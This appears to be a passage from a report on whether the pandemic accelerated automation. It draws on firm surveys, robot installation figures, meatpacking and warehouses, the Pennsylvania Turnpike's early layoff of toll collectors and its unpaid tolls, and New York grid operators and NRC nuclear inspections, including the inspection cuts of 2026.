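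Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2022), in *Creative Disruption*, surveyed nearly 7,000 Norwegian firms with more than ten employees in November 2020. Their question about new technology excluded programs for digital meetings and expressly mentioned robots and automation. Because of the pandemic, 41% of firms had adopted new technology, 38% had postponed it, and 21% had done both. These percentages don't show which effect was larger, because a firm that delayed a production line counts the same as one that introduced an ordering app.

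Of the Norwegian firms that adopted new technology because of the pandemic, 85% named digital tools, 5% automation and 1% robots. So around one in forty of all firms had automated anything or bought a robot in response to the pandemic. Barth and colleagues stress that two thirds of adopters described the change as permanent or as bringing forward a permanent change, and that most had not been planning it. Counted by firm, 29% of adopters had accelerated existing plans, 32% had made a permanent change in response to new conditions, and 34% called the change temporary. Of all the surveys, this one comes closest to separating acceleration from persistence, but managers answered nine months into the pandemic, before they could know what they would keep.

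Allowing for these differences, the three surveys mostly agree. Many firms bought digital tools in a hurry, mainly so that people could work apart, but few of them bought machines to do the work instead. Only Arntz and colleagues measured how investment in the most advanced technology changed, and they found that it fell.

### Robot installations since 2019

Ordinary industrial robots do not count as frontier technology, so a factory could have replaced a row of welders with robots without raising the German figures. Sales records would show such a purchase. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives the following numbers of robots installed each year, in thousands.

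| Year | Asia and Australia | Europe | The Americas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 284 | 76 | 55 |
| 2019 | 255 | 74 | 47 |
| 2020 | 274 | 66 | 39 |
| 2021 | 385 | 82 | 52 |
| 2022 | 404 | 85 | 56 |
| 2023 | 382 | 92 | 55 |
| 2024 | 402 | 85 | 50 |

Robot installations in Europe and the Americas fell in 2020, when it was hardest to bring staff into factories. They rose sharply in 2021, when postponed orders and recovering demand would both have pushed them up. The International Federation of Robotics called this a post-pandemic boom and expected it to fade in 2022, but installations stayed near their 2021 level.

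Whether factories installed more robots than they would have without the pandemic depends on the baseline, as it does in the surveys. Factories in the three regions installed about 2.5 million robots from 2020 to 2024. If installations had stayed at their 2019 level, the total would have been 1.9 million, which suggests that the pandemic gave them a large boost. If they had grown by 10% a year from 2019, the total would have been 2.5 million even without a boost. Growth of 10% is a reasonable assumption, since installations grew by 18% a year between 2014 and 2018.

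Europe and the Americas provide a clearer test because their numbers changed so little. Together they installed 131,000 robots in 2018 and 135,000 in 2024, and their total for 2020 to 2024 was about 1% higher than if every year had matched 2018. If the pandemic raised that total by 20%, the kind of boost Saadi Sedik and Yoo estimated, installations without it would have averaged about 110,000 a year, 9% below even the weak figure for 2019. That is possible, but it would mean the pandemic happened to prevent a long slump in robot buying.

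Most of the growth in robot installations was in China. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reported that factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, including 354,000 in China. Factories outside China installed about 246,000, almost the same number as in 2024. Installations rose 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reported an 11% fall across the European Union. If COVID-19 had given manufacturers a lasting reason to avoid depending on people, installations should have risen in more countries.

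Government policy could produce a surge in robot purchases without a lasting increase. British factories installed a record 3,800 robots in 2023, which the International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), attributes to a generous tax allowance for investment that ended after the first quarter of that year. Installations fell 35% to 2,500 in 2024, because the allowance had mostly changed when firms bought robots.

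The trade magazine Automation World surveyed people in manufacturing about buying robots. According to its *Robotics Adoption Survey Finds Ups, Downs, and a Few Surprises* (2021), 75.6% of respondents said the pandemic had not led their facility to buy any new robots. Of those that did, 80% bought five or fewer. The magazine's readers are probably keener on robots than manufacturers in general, so the share of buyers across manufacturing may have been even lower. Respondents mentioned labour costs (62.2%), capacity (54.1%) and a lack of available workers (37.8%) as reasons for buying robots. Only 16.2% mentioned keeping people apart.

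### Meatpacking

American meatpacking plants had as strong a reason as any factories in the country to replace people in 2020. Their workers stand close together on a cold, loud line, and each cuts the same part of every carcass that passes. Outbreaks closed some of the country's largest plants that April, and around the start of May the industry was slaughtering roughly 40% fewer cattle and pigs than a year earlier. Farmers had animals they could not sell, and shops rationed meat.

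The companies mainly tried to get the same people back. They put up screens between workstations, issued masks, checked temperatures and paid bonuses for attendance. Some plants saved labour by selling larger cuts with less trimming. On 28 April, President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over essential supplies, to keep the plants open. Many workers still stayed at home, and reopened plants ran slowly until enough of them returned. For those few weeks, workers had influence because the plants needed them, although many could not afford to stay away for long.

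Companies could not have solved the problem by buying machines in that time. Each carcass differs in size and shape, unlike cars of one model, and a cutter feels where the bone is and adjusts the knife. Poultry plants had long used machines to kill, pluck and gut birds of nearly uniform size, but beef plants still relied on people for most of the cutting. In figures that Saadi Sedik and Yoo compiled for 2014, American food manufacturers had about 5 robots per 1,000 employees, while car makers had 116. Automation World reported that robots in packaging mostly loaded, unloaded and stacked goods at either end of a line. Such robots did not replace the workers who cut meat.

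Larger investments came later and had more to do with unfilled jobs than with infection. Tyson Foods, one of the biggest American meat companies, announced in December 2021 that it would spend $1.3 billion on automation over three years. According to its annual reports, it employed about 141,000 people in autumn 2019 and 138,000 in autumn 2024, and it closed several chicken plants in between. Robots may have taken over some tasks, such as deboning and packing, but they had not replaced the workforce. American robot installations grew again in 2025, partly because of demand from the food industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). But the food industry also includes bakeries and bottling plants, and the growth came five years after the outbreaks, so it is poor evidence that the epidemic was responsible.

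### Warehouses

Unlike car factories, warehouses had far more work to do, because people stuck at home ordered more online. But every extra worker on the floor added to the risk of infection. Warehouse operators bought more robots, and Melonee Wise, who ran the warehouse robot company Fetch Robotics, told Automation World that the surge in online orders was the reason.

These purchases hardly appear in the table above, because the International Federation of Robotics counts mobile warehouse machines as service robots. A count limited to industrial robots therefore understates automation in logistics. In *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), the federation reported that makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than a year earlier, with transport and logistics the largest use. Judging whether the pandemic changed the pace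 would require a comparable series from before 2020, but records of service robots from that time are patchy.

Amazon, the largest company in the business, responded to the pandemic by hiring about 800,000 people. According to its annual reports, it had 798,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 1,608,000 two years later, including office and shop staff. It had bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, and by 2019 it was using about 200,000 robots, mostly low machines that carry whole shelves across the warehouse. It kept adding robots during and after the pandemic, and in mid-2025 announced that it had a million. By then its workforce had stopped growing, and it had 1,556,000 employees at the end of 2024.

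On these figures, Amazon went from about four employees per robot to fewer than two, and it probably employs fewer people than it would need without the machines. But the emergency itself did not lead to fewer jobs. The robots mainly took over walking and carrying. People still did most of the picking and packing of single items, because the items range from socks to glass jars and often lie jumbled together in one bin.

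The machines changed what the remaining workers control. In a warehouse without robots, a picker walks the aisles and can see a blocked exit or a leaking pallet. In one with mobile shelves, the picker stands at a station while software selects the next shelf and displays which item to take. The warehouse still depends on the picker, who can stop work but sees much less of what is going on. Amazon was already moving its warehouses in this direction before 2020, and the growth in orders led many more people to work this way.

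### Why factories waited

The pandemic met the first condition of the crisis claim by making human work harder to obtain and more expensive. Most manufacturers still did not automate in response, and the Norwegian firms gave reasons that fit the cost model in the first section. Of those that postponed new technology, 63% said that the pandemic made changes difficult to carry out, 55% mentioned uncertainty, and 55% mentioned delivery problems. Automation World reported that a conventional robot system can take 9 to 15 months to install, so it may arrive too late to help during the emergency. Installation also requires engineers to enter a building that other people are trying to avoid.

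Demand for their products also affected whether firms bought robots. An American supplier told Automation World that car makers, which are among the largest buyers of robots, had put big investments on hold because people had stopped driving. Manufacturers of medical equipment bought robots because they needed to produce more. In both cases, demand seems to have influenced the decision more than the risk of staff falling ill.

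Governments also made it cheaper to keep people. According to Gathmann and colleagues, up to six million German employees were on short-time work in the spring of 2020, with their hours cut by about half on average. A manufacturer that could keep its trained operators at the state's expense had less reason to replace them and would not have to recruit again afterwards. None of the surveys isolates the effect of these subsidies on automation, but the subsidies lowered the cost of keeping workers, which an emergency is supposed to raise.

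In manufacturing, the pandemic mostly moved office staff to remote work and delayed other investment, while production lines still needed people beside them. Logistics was already automating when the pandemic expanded it, and for two years firms hired people as well as buying robots. An employer that had already installed its machines when its staff had to go home would have faced few of the obstacles that held manufacturers back. The operator of a toll road in Pennsylvania was close to that position in March 2020.

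## The Pennsylvania Turnpike's toll collectors

A state commission runs the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a 565-mile network of toll roads. Drivers used to take a ticket where they entered and pay a collector where they left, with the toll based on distance. From 2000 they could instead use an E-ZPass, a transponder that toll equipment reads to charge the driver's account. In early 2020 the commission still employed about 500 people to collect tolls, more than a quarter of its staff.

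The Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission had already decided before the pandemic to do without toll collectors. According to TollRoadsNews' *PA Turnpike Announces 500 Fare-Collection Layoffs Due to Coronavirus Impacts* (2020), which reprints the commission's announcement, the commission first studied all-electronic tolling in 2011, began planning the conversion in 2013 and tried the system on parts of the network from 2016 to 2019. Cameras photograph the license plate of any vehicle without an E-ZPass, and the commission mails the registered owner a bill, under a system it calls Toll By Plate.

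### From suspension to layoffs

On 16 March 2020 the commission stopped taking cash, to protect staff and drivers from COVID-19, and called the measure temporary. In a letter to employees the same day, its chief executive, Mark Compton, assured them that the network would not convert until October 2021 and that they could stay in their jobs until at least January 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania Turnpike toll collectors are blindsided by sudden layoff* quotes the letter.

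Over the next two months the commission repeatedly told the collectors' union, the Teamsters, that its members would return to work when restrictions lifted. On 12 May commission officials met the state Senate's transport committee and did not mention layoffs. On 19 May the union ratified a new contract with higher wages and better severance pay.

Two weeks later, on 2 June, the commissioners voted unanimously to make the change permanent and lay off about 500 people, most of them collectors. The first of them left on 18 June. Severance was $700 per year worked, so a collector with 17 years of service was due $11,900 and some health benefits for up to two years.

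### The commission's reasons and its critics

Compton argued that the commission could not run a ticket system safely during an epidemic. If a collector tested positive, the commission would have to close that collector's interchange, which would mean shutting down ticketing everywhere. New York's Thruway, which also issued tickets, accepted the same risk. WXXI News' *Cash accepted again at Thruway tolls* (2020) reported that collectors there went back to work late on 3 June, the day after Pennsylvania's vote. Meanwhile, Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, was citing federal recognition that cases in the state had been falling for more than 42 days.

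The commission's toll revenue for the year to May was also down by more than $100 million, and traffic had dropped by almost half since March. The Bond Buyer, a newspaper on public finance, reported that the commission owed $14 billion and paid $800 million a year to service the debt, largely because state law had made it help pay for other transport. It had already frozen hiring and cut its capital budget by a quarter. But the collectors earned only $20 to $25 an hour, so the wages of the 492 laid off came to roughly $20 to $25 million a year if they all worked full time. Dismissing them could make up at most a quarter of the lost revenue, before counting benefits.

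At a hearing in June, senators asked Compton why he had chosen the collectors for layoffs. "Do you want the roads plowed?" he replied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Teamsters promise legal action after state lays off turnpike workers without warning*. The turnpike needed its maintenance crews to stay open in winter, but it had just run for eleven weeks without collectors.

Compton's other reason was that drivers had grown used to passing through the toll plazas without stopping, a habit that came from the emergency measure itself. He said there might be more accidents if some of them now had to stop for a collector.

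The union's allies in the legislature mostly objected to the timing and the secrecy. State Representative Patrick Harkins, who also spoke for two Teamster colleagues, accepted that the jobs were ending. But the workers had relied on having time to plan, and Harkins (2020) said the commission could have phased in the change on a shorter timetable. Senator John Sabatina rejected the health argument and said legislators had been led to believe layoffs were not a possibility. Senator Christine Tartaglione wanted the state's inspector general to investigate how the commission could agree to a contract and abandon its assurances within two weeks. Compton answered that the two sides had shaken hands on the contract in February, and that he had not foreseen the layoffs.

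William Hamilton of the Teamsters called the decision premeditated. The long-standing plan makes that somewhat plausible, but it doesn't show that the commission had already decided on early layoffs while it was still promising that the collectors would return. Seventeen senators asked Wolf to suspend the layoffs. He replied by offering help finding other state jobs.

The Illinois Tollway acted more gradually. It also stopped taking cash in March 2020, but it did not make the change permanent until February 2021 (TollRoadsNews, *Illinois Tollway*, 2021). It began training collectors to answer customers' calls, and they kept those jobs for about four years. In March 2024, according to their union, SEIU Local 73 (2024), the tollway broke off contract talks and announced that it would lay off 147 collectors and cash-handling staff.

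### Why so little stood in the way

Unlike most manufacturers in 2020, the turnpike commission already had the machines it needed, and it used its cameras and billing system from the first day. By June it knew that they worked when traffic was half its usual level, but it could not yet know how many of the people it billed would pay.

The union had little room to oppose the change in principle, because everyone involved had accepted that the jobs would go. It could still argue over the date, but there the collectors were protected only by assurances from Compton and the governor, which the commission could break with a vote at a regular meeting. The suspension of cash payments had no sunset clause setting an end date or conditions for lifting it, so the collectors would stay at home unless the commission acted to bring them back.

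### New Jersey's return to cash

The neighbouring New Jersey Turnpike Authority also stopped taking cash, on 24 March 2020, but only temporarily. In the meantime it used much the same technology as Pennsylvania. In *Cash toll collections suspended on the Turnpike and the Parkway* (2020), the authority told drivers without an E-ZPass that equipment in the lane would photograph their plates and that they would be billed by post. On 19 May, the day the Pennsylvania union ratified its contract, New Jersey's collectors returned to their booths in gloves, masks and plastic face shields.

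So having cameras and using them for eight weeks did not commit a toll authority to replacing its staff with them. Pennsylvania had an approved plan with a set date. New Jersey's board did not order a permanent system until September 2022, when it awarded a $914 million contract to design, install and run one, according to WTMR's *Garden State Parkway To Go All E-ZPass* (2022). Money may have mattered too, since New Jersey was about to raise tolls on its turnpike by 36%. Two authorities are too few to separate these explanations, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that Pennsylvania had no choice because of the virus.

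Pennsylvania's case shows acceleration rather than persistence, because the commission had already planned the change. Cash collection was due to end in October 2021 but ended in March 2020. The collectors' jobs were due to last until January 2022, but the cuts began in June 2020. Both changes came about 19 months early.

That figure is right only if the commission would have kept to its timetable, and toll authorities often don't. The Atlantic City Expressway became New Jersey's first all-electronic toll road when it stopped taking cash in January 2026, Nieto-Muñoz reported in the New Jersey Monitor. The New Jersey Turnpike had still not converted more than three years after the board's vote. If Pennsylvania's plan would have slipped in the same way, the collectors lost much more than 19 months of work to the pandemic.

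### The unpaid tolls

Collectors took the money before the driver left, but under Toll By Plate the commission has to find the driver afterwards. In the year to May 2021, it collected nothing for nearly 11 million of about 170 million trips, and more than $104 million went unpaid. The Associated Press obtained these figures through a public-records request. Its story in the Butler Eagle, *Free rides take $104M toll on Pa. Turnpike finances*, put the chance of riding free without an E-ZPass at nearly one in two. Compton told senators that September that collecting on 93% of trips was typical of American toll roads, according to WHYY's *Pa. Turnpike's $104M in unpaid tolls draws senators' scrutiny*.

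The amount kept growing, to $155 million in the year to March 2022, $180 million in a report of May 2024, and $237 million in the year to September 2025. Pittsburgh Union Progress (2025), a newspaper produced by striking journalists, broke down the trips in that last period by how drivers paid. Out of every 1,000 trips, 863 were by drivers with an E-ZPass, 59 by drivers who paid their bill within 150 days, and 55 by drivers who did not. The commission could not collect for the remaining 23, for reasons such as a covered or missing plate or a wrong registered address. More than half of the trips without an E-ZPass therefore brought in nothing within 150 days.

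Compton attributes the growth to higher tolls and heavier traffic, and says the share of drivers who do not pay is fairly steady. Higher tolls explain only a small part of the growth. Tolls rose 5% in both 2024 and 2025, and four annual rises of that size would have taken $104 million to about $126 million. Traffic recovering from the pandemic must account for much of the rest. But the share of trips that earned nothing also rose, from about 6.5% in the first year to 7.8%. The loss is larger by value, at about 11% of everything the commission was owed in the year to September 2025.

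The commission has used two collection agencies to pursue unpaid tolls, along with the state's transport department and attorney general. Since January 2023 it has been able to ask the department to suspend a vehicle's registration once the owner owes $250, down from $500. The department suspended 18,000 registrations in 2025, and the commission referred more than 100 of the worst cases for civil lawsuits. The commission mostly cannot enforce tolls against drivers from other states, because Pennsylvania has a toll enforcement agreement only with Delaware.

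The commission reports that enforcement brought in more than $70 million over five years (*PA Turnpike Financial Operations Improve, But Uncollected Tolls & Debt Persist*, 2026), less than a tenth of what went unpaid in that time. In an audit released in August 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General found that uncollected tolls and bad debt had increased significantly since the switch in June 2020, and concluded that the new powers had not brought in the outstanding money.

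Most of these losses resulted from the plan rather than the pandemic, since the commission would have been mailing bills from October 2021 anyway. The pandemic caused only the extra losses in the 19 months before that. At the rates reported at the time, unpaid tolls over those 19 months came to about $190 million, while dismissing the collectors early saved between $31 million and $39 million in wages. If drivers would have paid a collector more than about a fifth of those unpaid tolls, the early switch lost more in tolls than it saved in wages. The commission also saved on benefits and cash handling, and it charges drivers who pay by plate up to twice the E-ZPass rate, so the early switch could have either saved or lost money overall. Switching early also left the commission without the lower suspension threshold for almost three years, instead of the 15 months its original timetable implied.

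### What the collectors could notice and stop

Collecting a toll by hand is a small operational loop in which someone sees a vehicle, works out the charge and takes the money. Cameras and software now do this under supervisory operation, and people deal with the exceptions. A collector could also notice a drunk driver, a smoking engine or a lorry shedding its load, but nobody seems to have counted how often collectors reported such things. The accounts do include another loss, unpaid tolls from drivers whose muddy plates the cameras can't read. A collector could have taken cash from them.

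The collectors had learned in 2004 that they had little power to stop the turnpike. About 1,800 workers walked out on the day before Thanksgiving, one of the busiest of the year on American roads, in the first strike in the turnpike's 64-year history. The dispute was partly about the commission wanting to be able to lay people off as E-ZPass spread. The commission let everyone through free for a day. The Vindicator's *Striking turnpike workers seek fellow Teamster help* reported that managers then staffed the booths and charged a flat $2 for a car and $15 for a commercial vehicle. Transport Topics' *News Briefs* listed 220 managers and nearly fifty temporary workers.

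The strike lasted seven days and cost the commission $2.2 million in tolls. Its executive director, Joe Brimmeier, said afterwards that he could make more money with a flat toll and no expensive equipment, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Who Needs All That Toll Collecting Stuff Anyway?* (2005). The commission had found, sixteen years before the collectors left, that it could manage for a week without them. Traffic did not depend on them, although part of the turnpike's income did.

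Reporters exposed the unpaid tolls using their right to see public records, and state auditors did so using their right to inspect the accounts. Neither group needed toll collectors. But the commission lost some of its own ability to audit tolls because it laid off toll auditors along with the collectors, as WHYY's *Turnpike audit finds uncollected toll problem grows to $155M* noted.

The turnpike is also losing its manual fallback. Managers could take over during the 2004 strike because there were booths to stand in and drivers expected to stop. In the east of the state, vehicles now pass under gantries at full speed, and the commission expects to replace the remaining western plazas in 2027. If the cameras or the billing system failed after that, the commission could not send managers out to collect tolls by hand. Traffic would keep moving, but the commission would have to let everyone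 through free, as it did on the first day of the strike.

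## Grid operators and nuclear inspectors in the United States

The Pennsylvania Turnpike could let drivers through free when nobody was there to collect tolls, but an electricity grid has no similar fallback. Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. If supply and demand differ too much, equipment disconnects to protect itself, and whole regions can lose power. In March 2020, New York had the worst outbreak in the country, and the people who kept the state's grid in balance were working 12-hour shifts together in a control room.

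### New York's control rooms

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is a non-profit company that runs the high-voltage grid and the electricity market for New York State's nearly 20 million residents. Every few minutes, its software calculates how much each power station should generate. Seven operators per shift watch the results on dozens of screens, give instructions to power stations and local utilities, and handle problems the software can't, such as a line that fails in a storm. This is supervisory operation, so NYISO had automated much of the work long before the pandemic.

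NYISO could not easily bring in other people either. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, requires these operators to pass a certification exam and keep their certificates current through regular training. Even a certified operator from another state would have had to learn New York's lines and procedures. In March 2020, NERC and the federal energy regulator announced that, until the end of the year, they would accept the pandemic as a reason for not meeting the certification requirement. The waiver helped operators whose certificates were about to lapse, but it did not add new operators who knew the system. Working from home was hardly an option, because NERC's security standards tightly restrict outside access to grid control systems.

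*Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020), published by the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), describes how NYISO isolated its operators. Thirty-one operators, two managers, two maintenance workers and two café workers volunteered to live at work. They slept in camping trailers, had their temperatures checked twice a day, and each carried a personal telephone handset to and from the control room. The night shift lived at the main control centre near Albany and the day shift at a backup centre about 15 miles away, so an infection on one shift could not spread to the other. The volunteers moved in on 23 March and stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). Families could visit on Thursdays but had to stay outside the gates.

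The rota had a little slack. Seven operators on each of two daily shifts make 98 individual shifts a week, so 31 operators would each have worked about three, or 38 hours. If an infection had left one site's operators unable to work, the other 15 or 16 would have had to work about 75 hours a week each.

The emergency also changed the operators' work. With offices and shops closed, daytime demand fell to levels that Scott Heinbach, one of the isolated operators, had never seen. Voltage tends to rise when demand is low and power stations stay connected, so the operators had to focus on keeping it from rising beyond safe limits, the reverse of their usual problem. It is a bad idea to hand a grid over to new software in such unfamiliar conditions.

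In the cost model from the first section, the emergency added very little to the cost of keeping people. NYISO paid for trailers, tests and meals for 37 people. Its complete dependence on its operators protected them from removal, because replacing them would have required a control system that nobody was selling.

National Grid, a utility that runs power lines in New York, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, also isolated people, about 200 in all, some of whom slept on air mattresses in its buildings. Two years later, Governing's *State Grid Operator Boosts Emergency Plans to Keep Lights On* reported what both companies had changed. NYISO had added compulsory vaccination, testing and contact tracing to its pandemic plan. National Grid had introduced staggered arrivals and single-occupancy trucks, and worked with the Canadian companies that usually help it in emergencies. Neither mentioned training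 more operators as a reserve. The changes made operators less likely to fall ill together but did not reduce the companies' dependence on them.

### Longer hours at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants also kept their operators on site. They closed control rooms to most other staff and divided security guards into small groups, so that one infection would not spread from shift to shift. Some plants had a harder problem because they were in a refuelling outage, when a large temporary workforce comes in to replace fuel and do maintenance while the reactor is shut down.

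The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, limits how long people in safety-related jobs can work. The usual limits are 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. On 28 March 2020, the NRC told the industry by letter that it would consider granting short-staffed plants exemptions of up to 60 days. Exempted plants could have people work up to 86 hours in seven days. They still had to keep to the 16-hour daily limit, give workers at least six days off in any 30, and schedule no more than 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. They also had to watch staff for signs of fatigue and let them declare themselves unfit to work.

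Seven 12-hour shifts come to 84 hours. The normal weekly limit is 72, so a worker on 12-hour shifts has to take a day off each week. The higher limit allowed exempted workers to go two weeks without one.

Plants could also request exemptions from medical examinations that staff could not obtain and from drills that would have gathered large groups. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), the agency decided these requests case by case, and each exemption ended on a set date unless the plant asked for another. These measures let plants get through a staff shortage with the people they had, but those people might be worse at noticing trouble. For example, an operator on a thirteenth consecutive shift is more likely to misread an alarm, even while still satisfying a staffing rule.

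### Inspectors at home

The NRC also stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They walk through the buildings, check equipment, watch the operators, read records and talk to staff. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering or radiation protection. None of these inspectors help run the reactor, so a plant can generate electricity without them for as long as the NRC allows it.

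When the pandemic began, the NRC could therefore send its inspectors home without affecting the power supply. Franke (2022) describes the agency's response in *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned, Best Practices*. The agency ordered most of its staff to work from home on 19 March 2020. On 6 April it told resident inspectors to go to their plants once every three days, and it postponed all routine on-site inspections by regional and headquarters staff. These inspections began to resume after new guidance on 28 May. They were often hybrid, with inspectors reading documents at home and making a shorter trip to look at equipment. Sometimes a resident inspector looked at the equipment for a specialist who stayed away.

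Many plants gave resident inspectors laptops or remote connections to their networks, so when something went wrong, an inspector could check the reactor's readings from home instead of driving in first. Inspectors told Franke's working group that this was a significant improvement. Plant managers liked virtual meetings but complained that hybrid inspections often ran past their planned end date. The working group confirmed this, and found that it happened mainly because inspectors struggled to get the information they needed remotely.

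As on-site work resumed, the NRC seems to have treated operators as essential and some of its own checks as work that could wait. The first NRC staff from outside to return to plants were the examiners who test new reactor operators, because plants needed a supply of licensed people. But the agency judged mock attacks, in which a team posing as intruders tests a plant's guards, to be unsafe whatever the local infection rate. In 2020 it used a smaller substitute, although it had determined that the substitute would not meet its duties under the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Franke's group observed that both decisions helped plants keep critical posts filled, but could not tell whether the agency had applied the same reasoning to other inspections.

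### What inspectors missed in 2020

The inspector general's audit was broadly favourable. Inspection hours fell in spring 2020 but then recovered, and the year's total was similar to that of 2018. Inspectors completed nearly all the required procedures at nearly all plants, often examining more than the minimum number of items, but they left at least one procedure unfinished at 19 sites. Most of the gaps involved refuelling outages, when inspectors can see parts of a plant that are closed off or too radioactive to enter while the reactor is running. Inspectors who missed an outage could not make up for it later in the year.

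The auditors' main criticism was that the NRC had not examined how the changes affected what inspectors found, so the effects were unclear. Its early reviews had counted completed procedures and collected good ideas from staff. The auditors also pointed out that a procedure could be recorded as complete after less inspection than usual. If a plant did less maintenance because of the virus, inspectors had fewer important jobs to watch, and the agency's records system allowed them to close a procedure early for that reason. People outside the agency worried that inspectors would miss chance conversations in the corridor, where a plant worker might mention a problem.

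Figures the NRC published five years later suggest they were right to worry. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, separates minor problems that inspectors discovered from those that came to light on their own, for instance when a pump failed. The number discovered by inspectors fell much more steeply up to 2020 than the number that came to light on their own, and rose more afterwards. King, the agency's top staff official, attributes the low point in 2020 to the pandemic's effect on inspections and the later rise to recovery from it. If plants had simply been running better that year, the two numbers should have fallen at more similar rates.

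The number of problems that inspectors recorded had been falling since 2015, partly because the NRC had trained them to apply its reporting threshold more consistently. The missed outages may also explain some of the drop, and nobody has separated their effect from that of working at home. Still, inspectors worked about as many hours in 2020 as in 2018 but reported fewer problems, so hours alone are a poor measure of oversight.

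The NRC's staff mostly concluded that inspectors needed to be at the plants. Darrell Roberts, a senior NRC official, said there was "no suitable remote substitute" for some on-site work (Roberts, in *Licensing and Oversight Lessons from the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Franke's group reported broad agreement that on-site inspection was the most effective method for most purposes, and expected that inspectors could rarely do an entire inspection remotely. A foreign regulator told the group that its remote inspections had worked because inspectors already knew the plants and their staff. If so, an agency that inspects mainly from a distance would gradually lose the familiarity that makes remote inspection work.

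An early internal review recommended more remote work for resident inspectors in normal times. Gibbs reports in *Lessons Learned and Best Practices on Oversight of Operating Reactors* that some staff objected because they wanted to apply the lessons only in future emergencies, while others objected because they wanted to expand telework immediately.

In November 2021 the NRC told its resident inspectors to return to their normal presence on site, though it still let inspectors meet some objectives by other means. It then cancelled that guidance, and its *Guidance for Resident Inspectors* dates the return to full inspection to 11 May 2023. The emergency moved inspectors away only temporarily, partly because the written inspection programme had stayed in force and gave everyone a standard to return to.

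### The inspection cuts of 2026

Less than three years later, on 25 March 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to shrink the baseline programme, the inspections that every plant receives however good its record. Together with changes from 2025 and security cuts that the commissioners approved on 3 April, the vote reduced baseline inspection by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. King's paper gives the following annual inspection hours for a typical site.

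| Area of inspection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. King puts the net reduction in their own inspections at 232 hours, so most of the 773 hours being cut come from visits by specialists. For engineering inspections, for example, the NRC used to send a six-person team to each plant every four years to study its design in depth, and smaller teams in the other three years. It will now send an average of two and a half people for two weeks each year, and one of them may be a resident inspector. Resident inspectors will also take over the work of a team that came every two years to check whether the plant was finding and fixing its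 own problems.

A second change limits which findings the public can see. Until now, inspectors have published some findings of very low safety significance because the fault could have led to something worse. Under the new criteria, they will generally publish a finding only if the fault had an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that would not have worked. Plants must still correct unpublished faults. King expects fewer published findings and concedes that outsiders may lose confidence in the inspections as a result. The reviewer for one of the NRC's four regions refused to concur with the paper, and the agency withheld the text of a formal objection to the new criteria.

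The security changes are proportionally larger. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that inspectors will use about half the previous resources and will assess a plant's security as a whole instead of checking separate requirements one by one. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that by 2028 plants will run the mock attacks that the NRC has led, while the agency observes. The NRC will still review and approve the scenarios. Its staff had also proposed no longer labeling the results "effective" or "ineffective", arguing that the labels encouraged people to think about winning and losing (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026)).

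### Why the regulator cut inspections, and what critics say

King's case rests on 25 years of safety records. The number of events that brought a plant measurably closer to an accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the programme, despite a slight recent rise. Inspectors have made about 70% fewer serious findings a year on average since 2015 than before. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7%. King argues that plants have earned a lighter regime by improving their equipment and maintenance, and that inspectors were spending many hours on procedures that found little. For example, the problem-solving team had not made any of the more serious findings in its area in the past ten years.

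Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, drew the opposite lesson from the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. She told CNN that the plant owner's own inspections had missed safety problems (Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). An NRC employee who spoke anonymously did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but did expect inspectors to miss things. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," the employee said. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to a reduction in itself, but wanted the agency to check afterwards whether it had been right.

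Edwin Lyman, who follows nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the new mock attacks to professional wrestling, because the people being tested will run the test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes him as saying that the arrangement violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. His point about conflicts of interest is strong, because a plant manager has a reason to prefer an attack that the guards can stop, and the NRC's right to approve the scenario only partly removes that conflict. The broader criticism about self-inspection is somewhat weaker, because resident inspectors, who don't work for the plant, will still be there every day.

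The central disagreement is over how much inspection contributed to the improvement. The records King cites date from when inspectors spent around 2,000 hours a year at each site. They would look much the same whether inspections had become unnecessary or had helped to keep plants careful. Plant modifications clearly account for some of the improvement, but the record cannot show how plants will behave with 1,245 hours. The pandemic is the closest thing to a test, but total hours barely fell in 2020.

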